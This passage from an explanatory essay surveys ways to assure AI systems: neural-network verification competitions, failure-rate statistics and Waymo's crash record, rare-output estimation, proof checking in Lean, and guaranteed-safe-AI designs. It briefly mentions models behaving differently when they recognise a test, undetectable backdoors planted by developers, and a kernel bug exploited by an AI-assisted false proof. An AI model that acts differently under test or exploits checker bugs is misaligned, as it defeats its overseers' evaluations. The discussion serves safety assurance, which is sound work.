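The simplest method tracks the range of each node separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. In fact y is never more than 1, because a and b can't both be positive, but tracking each range separately misses this. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that range-based methods can make "stupid mistakes" of this kind, though it adds that they work well in practice.

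A better method keeps each limit as a formula in x. For every x between −1 and 1,

a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When we add these limits, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the specification.

In larger networks, limits of this kind also leave gaps, which can build up from layer to layer as the errors did in the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues. The verifier can then split the problem into cases by whether a particular node's input is positive or negative. In the example, if x is positive then b is zero, and if x is negative then a is zero, so even the simplest method gives y ≤ 1 in both cases. But a network with k undecided nodes can need up to 2ᵏ cases, so splitting can become too slow to use.

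### What current verifiers can handle

Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting into cases. It settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives some of its results.

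| Network | Weights | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (45 networks) | 13,000 each | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of flight data | 139 proved, 47 refuted, out of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 each | Rewording a sentence does not change its category | 418 proved, 662 refuted, out of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to a photo do not change its label | 123 proved out of 200 |
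| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | Slight changes to a photo do not change its label | 36 refuted out of 45 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Slight changes to a photo do not change its label | 18 proved out of 18 |

When researchers first posed the questions about collision avoidance, some took days to answer and others remained unsolved. Three tools can now answer all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The traffic-sign results show that verifiers are also good at finding faults.

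These results are a long way from a guarantee about a leading AI model. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16. Factors other than size also matter, because verifiers had more trouble with the small vision transformers than with VGG-16. The properties are also narrow. Each proof about VGG-16 covers slight changes to a single photo, sometimes to one pixel and sometimes to every pixel. The sentence classifiers receive lists of numbers from a separate language model, which the proofs do not cover. None of the properties resembles "this system will not deceive its users", which nobody can yet state exactly.

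Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues report one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 955 from the last-placed tool, an early prototype. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers. However, the organisers penalised it on other tests, and this test contained few if any false properties that could have exposed a mistake. Rounding is another problem because many verifiers' proofs apply to exact arithmetic, while the networks run on computers that round numbers. The organisers want to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

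### Proofs written by AI

AI is reducing the work that verification takes. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it came second in the competition. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties.

AI can also write the proofs. Its mistakes matter less here than in most other work, because the checking program rejects any proof with an invalid step. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of proofs about software written in Rust, calls proof writing "an ideal fit for unreliable LLMs". At the time, language models still had trouble finding the invariants on which a proof by induction depends, and using the models took considerable time and money. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that two reasoning models correctly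 identified a proof as coming from seL4 but misused one of seL4's specialised commands. Given the theorems that AI models have proved since then, these failures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

One safeguard that Gumbau Mezquita discusses is requiring an AI to attach a proof of safety to every action. This would prevent the AI from taking a safe action if the proof was too long. If AI can write long proofs easily and a computer can check them quickly, the requirement would block fewer safe actions and be more practical. People would still have to decide exactly what the proofs should establish and whether the assumptions about the hardware and surroundings are true.

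AI will help less with proofs about trained networks than with proofs about ordinary software. In a project like seL4, much of the effort goes into writing out what the designers already know about why the code is correct, and an AI can take over that work. With a trained network, someone first has to discover why a property holds. An AI may do this too, but if the property depends on millions of small effects cancelling out, there may be no proof much shorter than checking every case.

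## What testing can establish without derivation

Even if the necessity claim is true and nobody can work out from a capable AI system's weights what it will do, developers can run the system many times and count its failures. Park preferred experiments of this kind to interpreting an AI's internals. Counting works equally well whether or not the system has a shortcut, because the tester only has to judge whether each output is acceptable.

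### The rule of three

If every trial fails independently with probability p, the probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives such a record a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If n trials produce no failures, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*, and it relies on ln(1 − p) being almost exactly −p for small p. Showing that a rate is under one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

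The 95% means that if the system's true failure rate were one in a million or higher, a test of three million trials would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the system's failure rate is below one in a million.

Whether a failure rate of one in a million is low enough depends on the harm a failure could do and on the number of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one failure per million, a billion queries produce a thousand failures. A thousand wrong answers about train times may be tolerable, but a thousand usable sets of instructions for making a nerve agent would not be.

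### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended this figure as reasonable. Even at that rate, a given system has a probability of about 0.1 of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

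In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to confirm by testing that a system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing, so a tester with one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

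Developers normally repair faults as they find them, and *reliability growth models* use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict the repaired program's reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program. Between the first repair and the sixth, its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. At ten inputs a second, the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

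Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In the records of one command-and-control system, twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and they saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

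They also asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they calculated that after t₀ hours without failure,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

For an observer with no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Only other evidence, such as a proof or experience with similar systems, can justify more confidence. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours, the observer must essentially have believed it could before the test began.

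Faster computers have since let engineers simulate very long tests, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts then shift to whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although the limit depends on the system. Butler and Finelli had calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to show a certain reliability, while a system receiving one input a day would need only about 1.3 years to show the same reliability if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second.

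Irreducibility matters for testing in one respect, which is that testers can't skip ahead to a late failure. If a failure appears only after an irreducible system has run for a thousand hours, they have to compute the whole run to see it. A faster machine can finish sooner, but it still has to compute the same steps.

### What the statistics assume

The rule of three relies on three assumptions, and all of them are difficult to satisfy with AI.

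- **The trials are independent.** A tester who writes 100 questions and rewords each one 30,000 times has three million trials. But if failures depend mostly on the subject of the question, this is closer to 100 trials, which support a rate below only about 3%.
- **The system stays the same.** Strictly, a clean record applies to one set of weights. After further training, the old trials are evidence about a different system. The developer may have good reasons to think that little has changed, but those reasons have to come from somewhere other than the count.
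- **The test conditions are like those of use.** Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Some of an AI system's users will also search deliberately for inputs that make it fail, which randomly chosen tests do not imitate.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in use.

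### Waymo's record

Driverless cars provide an unusually large set of real trials. Waymo, which runs robotaxi services in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
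|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. These counts include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

The result depends on the comparison group. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For the first row, it also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and show the same 82% reduction, so the adjustment does not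 explain the result. The comparison group includes all drivers, even drunk ones. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat, but Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive.

Independent researchers have also found a reduction, though smaller and on a different measure. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. The exception was Austin, where the driverless cars had a higher rate than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how much work it took to make the two kinds of crash report comparable.

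This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people on city streets than human drivers would have, and nobody had to derive the cars' behaviour from their software to get it. But even 271 million miles is too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. By the rule of three, a record with no fatal crashes would only support a fatal crash rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average for deaths.

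These averages could not have shown a failure that came to light in November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and that another appeared to try to get round a highway patrol traffic break. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo told Paoletto that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

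Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven relatively few freeway miles. It counts crashes, so a car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone does not add to the count. Even a record that included freeways might contain few relevant trials. If a car meets a closed lane once in 10,000 miles, for example, 100 million miles include only 10,000 tests of its response.

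The incidents also illustrate the other two assumptions. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make most of theirs separately, so three cars in one closure are not three independent failures. The system had also changed. Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions, corrective action and a June recall, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes. The repair evidently did not work in every case. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

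Waymo's crash rates also combine many versions of its software. The company argues that separating them would leave too few miles for each, and it assesses every new version by other methods before release. The overall record is therefore better evidence of how the company develops software than of how safe the current version is.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A pass-or-fail count leaves out how likely each query is to get a harmful answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses on the first attempt might get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query gets a harmful answer its *elicitation probability*. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test can often predict the highest ones in a much larger set of queries.

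Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then elicit the failure about 1.7% of the time, although a tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

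The researchers fit a straight line to suitably transformed probabilities for the ten riskiest test queries and extend it. They can measure these tiny probabilities without sampling millions of answers because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful answer gives the chance of that exact answer in a single pass. However, the model might give the same dangerous information in other words, which this calculation would miss.

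Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how successful the most successful query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries.

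The forecast can also combine many small risks. The probability of at least one harmful answer to n queries, each asked once, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a behavior, the chance that at least one does is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

This improves on the rule of three because a developer can forecast a failure that has not yet happened. But it replaces a statistical guarantee with an assumption that the pattern among the riskiest test queries continues beyond them. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers cannot assume such smoothness in software, where one unusual combination of events can cause a sudden failure. Language models seem smoother in the cases Jones and colleagues tried. However, their test queries came from the same source as the larger set, and their simulated attackers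 did not learn from failed attempts as real ones do.

### Estimating rare outputs from inside the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, has tried to estimate rare failures by using a network's internals as well as its outputs. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the problem exactly. Given a network M, a distribution of inputs D and a property C that an output either has or lacks, the aim is to estimate

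P[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D,

when this probability is too small to measure by sampling. If a tester tries a million inputs and sees no failure, the result looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton worked with small language models and with the simplest possible behaviour, in which the model ranks one particular token highest as its next output.

They compared two approaches. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that are more likely to cause the behaviour, then weights the results to match normal use. An input that is 1,000 times as common in the search as in normal use counts for one-thousandth as much. *Activation extrapolation* records the network's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a smooth distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the behaviour. It can do this without finding any input that causes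 the behaviour.

Suppose a network outputs a certain token only when that token's score is higher than every other. Over 10,000 ordinary inputs, its score falls short of the highest by an average of 12 points, with a standard deviation of 2. For the token to win, the gap would have to be six standard deviations smaller than average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, that happens about once in a billion inputs. The tester has estimated the probability of a one-in-a-billion event from 10,000 runs, but the estimate could be wrong by many orders of magnitude if the extremes don't follow the curve.

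Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a mixed result for ARC's wider aim, because importance sampling is a more efficient form of testing that still depends on finding examples of the failure, while ARC hoped to estimate risks that no search would find.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by breaking a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A simple version starts with 1,000 random inputs, keeps the 100 that bring the target token closest to ranking first, and makes varied copies of them that stay at least as close. It then repeats the process, keeping the best tenth each round. If the token ranks first after nine rounds, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion, from roughly 10,000 inputs instead of billions.

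The paper also proposes a better way to score such estimates. Ordinary squared error barely penalizes a method that answers 10⁻⁹ when the truth is 10⁻⁵, because both numbers are close to zero, even though the true risk is 10,000 times the estimate. The new family of scores is designed for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude, where underestimates miss real failures and overestimates waste effort on false alarms.

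Nearly all these methods need some warning that a failure is close, such as a rising score or an elicitation probability above zero. A network that misbehaves only when it sees a particular long password may give no such warning, because a nearly correct password has no more effect than a random one. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a network's outputs will find. Ordinary training may never produce anything like this backdoor, but the proof means that no efficient method based only on outputs can work for every network, even if the networks are quick to run.

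### Scaling laws

Developers also want to predict systems that they have not yet trained. Scaling laws do this for a model's average error. In a common form, the loss L of a language model with N weights, trained on D tokens of text, is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to smaller models. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. In a well-known 2022 study by DeepMind, α was about 0.34, so doubling the number of weights reduces the second term by about a fifth. This is a form of coarse-graining, since the formula follows one average and ignores everything else about the network.

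Predictions of that average can be excellent. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems. It had less success predicting performance on hindsight neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible from the odds rather than the outcome. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

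Other abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, even though the loss fell smoothly. Part of the reason may be how researchers measure them. Suppose a task counts as solved only if 20 tokens in a row are right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time solves the task less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from this kind of scoring, and that performance improves steadily on a finer measure, such as accuracy on each token. Jones and colleagues benefit in the same way from replacing a pass-or-fail result with a probability.

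A finer measure helps only if someone has already thought of the ability and can score attempts at it. The jump also still matters, because a model that completes a dangerous task 82% of the time poses a different risk from one that almost never does. The change in how networks learn modular addition, described earlier, was also gradual on the right measure, but Nanda and colleagues found that measure only after they had worked out the circuit.

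The average loss is a poor measure of rare failures. If a model gave a disastrous output once in every million tokens, and each of those tokens added 10 to the total loss, the average would rise by only 0.00001. Two models with the same average loss to three decimal places could therefore differ greatly in how often they do serious harm.

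## Checking outputs and restricting the system

People can sometimes check an answer without knowing anything about the system that produced it, because many answers are far easier to check than to find. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding these factors took him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check them with a single multiplication, which would work equally well if they had come from a machine that nobody understood.

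Checking a result can be easier than finding it, even if the process is irreducible. In 1992 the cryptographer Joe Kilian described a way for one computer to check the result of another's long calculation. The checking computer examines a few randomly chosen parts of a specially encoded record of the calculation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this takes far less work than repeating the calculation and leaves only a tiny chance of accepting a wrong result. In principle, someone could check the colour of a cell in Rule 30's millionth row this way. The first computer would still have to run every step, so the method doesn't provide a shortcut for finding the colour.

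### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and the proof's Lean source code instead of a conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

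Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules of logic. A small component called the *kernel* does this checking the same way whoever wrote the proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that people needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

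Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines. Someone who read 1,000 lines an hour would need more than eight working years to get through it. Yet the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had vetted it, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it before there was a proof.
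2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks and reports, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, and all six kernels he used accepted it.

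Nobody had to predict what Claude would do, interpret its activations, or fully understand the proof. Rubinstein also drafted a readable account with the help of AI models, but the 22 November version, which is 265 pages long, still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to believe the theorem before anyone could explain in ordinary mathematical language why it is true.

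### What the check assumes

A checking program can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The proof exploited a mistake in the kernel. An out-of-date version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of a different mistake. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

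In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. He knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura, Lean's creator, replied that a false proof had needed two separate bugs to succeed, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs.

Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche that has its own proof of reliability. Claude wrote the program and the proof under the supervision of the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, as long as the set theory it uses is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still cause an error, so Breitner also produced a version in a second programming language.

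The assumption about set theory is modest. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean establishes exactly the same theorems in second-order arithmetic as the usual axioms of set theory plus an axiom that certain very large sets exist. Second-order arithmetic is a language that covers much of ordinary mathematics. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

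A more common problem is that the computer checks the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

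In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily think its main theorem had been checked. Some statements are also very long. In one AI-generated library, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

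The English proof that comes with a checked theorem may also be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match its written proof. The mismatch doesn't affect the theorem that Lean checked, but it means the check is no evidence for the written argument. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result does not stop experts from checking a particular statement.

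### Answers without a checker

Most questions people ask an AI have no checker like Lean. Suppose a government asks whether to raise the minimum wage. Nobody can write a program that grades the answer, because people disagree about what the policy should achieve. Even if they agreed that it should raise the incomes of the poorest workers, they would have to wait years for the result, and they would never see what would have happened under the other choice. Officials can check the sources and arithmetic in the AI's advice, but the advice could still be bad even if both are correct.

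Computer code is an intermediate case because programmers can test it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple argues that a proof checker will be much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, which a program can pass by handling only the cases they contain.

A check also covers only the property someone chose to check. A working method for breaking a bank's encryption would pass any test of correctness and could still do enormous harm. The file containing an answer can be dangerous too. Xena's author isolated Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of the computer before compiling it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. For the Riemann proof, the final checks used an exported copy that could not run as a program.

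### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to check an AI's actions in the way Lean checks its theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people could require even an "inscrutable" AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches with three components:

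- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For example, suppose an AI decides each hour how much water to release from a reservoir. According to the world model, rivers raise the level by at most 5 cm an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 8 cm. The specification is that the level must never exceed 500 cm. If the level is h and the AI proposes a release that would lower it by r, the verifier accepts the proposal only if

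h + 5 − r ≤ 500.

Otherwise a simple backup program opens the gates fully. At 498 cm, a release of 2 cm could leave the level at 501 cm, so the verifier rejects it, and the backup lowers the level to 495 cm or less. Fully open gates always lower the water faster than the rivers can raise it, so if the level starts at 500 cm or below, it never rises above 500 cm. As with the chess program's legal moves, the guarantee holds even if the AI is irreducible.

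#### Modelling the world

The reservoir's guarantee fails if a storm raises the water by 12 cm an hour. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objected more generally that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". New physics is probably the smaller danger, because engineers are much more likely to leave out something they could have known about. They kept using Newton's laws for bridges after Einstein because the corrections are negligible at that scale.

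Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should allow for more possibilities than will occur. The reservoir's operators don't need to forecast chaotic weather if they can put a limit on how severe it will be. Suppose they allow for storms that bring 12 cm an hour for up to ten hours. With the gates fully open, the water would rise by 4 cm an hour, so they would have to keep the level below 460 cm before a storm, storing 40 cm less water to get the stronger guarantee.

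This reply works less well when people are part of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a driverless car's test record might stop applying if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars. But that change would also invalidate a world model that left it out. If an AI gives advice, a cautious world model would have to include almost anything a listener might do next, so the verifier would reject nearly every sentence. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people can precisely model social systems as well as physical ones is therefore the least convincing part of their case. Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about modelling complex systems are more convincing here than in their argument that AGI is impossible.

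#### Writing the specification

The reservoir specification also doesn't cover the town downstream. If the backup program opens the gates fully and floods the town, the proof is still valid. An engineer could add a limit on the flow, but would then have to think of what else the specification omits.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally, although researchers have proposed definitions. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. People must still decide which outcomes count as harmful and how much risk to accept. Ammann recognises that specifications embody these choices, and expects people to concentrate on checking specifications as AI takes over writing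 proofs. That could be a lot of checking, because even a theorem about exact mathematical objects can need thousands of lines of definitions.

A tester also has to know what counts as a failure, so testing does not avoid this problem entirely. But the tester can judge each case as it arises, whereas someone writing a specification has to decide them all in advance.

#### What the British programme has delivered

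The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on this approach, which Dalrymple originally directed. When the programme began in 2024, its leaders hoped to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. They also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

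Both aims have changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because it expected general models to gain the same abilities anyway. It later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. By May 2026 Ammann, the new director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

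The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically, and is working with companies on possible products. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Some of their projects have ended and others continue, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA has apparently not yet announced a deployed AI system with the kind of guarantee it first planned.

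The evidence for the approach is better in ordinary software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. ARIA cancelled the physical applications for reasons other than a failed guarantee, but their cancellation leaves the hardest part of the idea, a trustworthy model of an open environment, largely untested.

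### Restriction as a design choice

Developers can also make a system easier to assure by restricting its autonomy, its generality or its knowledge of dangerous subjects. Each restriction makes the system less useful in a different way.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices. A separate program allows at most 50 payments a day, each of no more than £200, and only to approved suppliers. The company can then lose at most £10,000 a day through the agent's payments, however the agent works inside, but staff have to handle every bill above £200. Requiring a person to approve every action would take much more staff time. If the agent took 1,000 actions a day and each took two minutes to review, the reviews would take about 33 hours a day. Approval also adds little safety when the reviewer can't judge the proposal, as when an ordinary player is asked to approve a chess program's moves.

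Restricting generality makes it easier to say exactly what a system should do. The networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions are small, and their inputs and outputs have fixed meanings, which is one reason engineers could prove things about them. The necessity claim does not apply to such narrow systems. But an organisation that replaces one general model with twenty narrow ones has to build and maintain all twenty, and none of them will help with a task that nobody anticipated. Developers who want to sell a general assistant therefore have a reason to reject this restriction.

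A developer can also keep a general model but leave dangerous material, such as work on biological weapons, out of its training data. This makes the model less useful to vaccine developers. It also gives weaker assurance than a spending limit does, because a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from what it has learned, and anyone who can download the weights might train it further. One developer's restraint doesn't bind the others, as ARIA found when it revised its plans.

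### Replacing a network with a program

If researchers can work out exactly what a learned component does, they can write an ordinary program to do the same job and discard the network. Consider a network that adds two binary numbers one digit at a time, from right to left. It receives digits a and b and has to remember only whether to carry a 1 from the previous column. If researchers find that its internal memory always falls into one of two clusters, they can label these c = 0 and c = 1 and record what the network does in all eight cases. The table reduces to two rules:

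- The output digit is a XOR b XOR c.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1.

Engineers can check the eight cases and then prove by induction that the program adds numbers of any length.

In 2024 Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues automated this process for small networks that read a sequence one item at a time. Their method simplifies a trained network, looks for a small set of states or whole numbers in its memory, finds rules that connect them, and writes the result as a Python program. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks. The same could be done by hand for the network that learned modular addition, a task that takes one line of code.

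Programmers could already have solved these tasks without a network. Nobody has extracted a comparable program from a large language model, and a short one may not exist. Extracting only the part that researchers understand would discard whatever the rest contributes, including the ability to handle unusual inputs. Where extraction works, the program may have no shortcut, but it is much easier to prove things about than the network.

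The table compares these methods with proof and testing.

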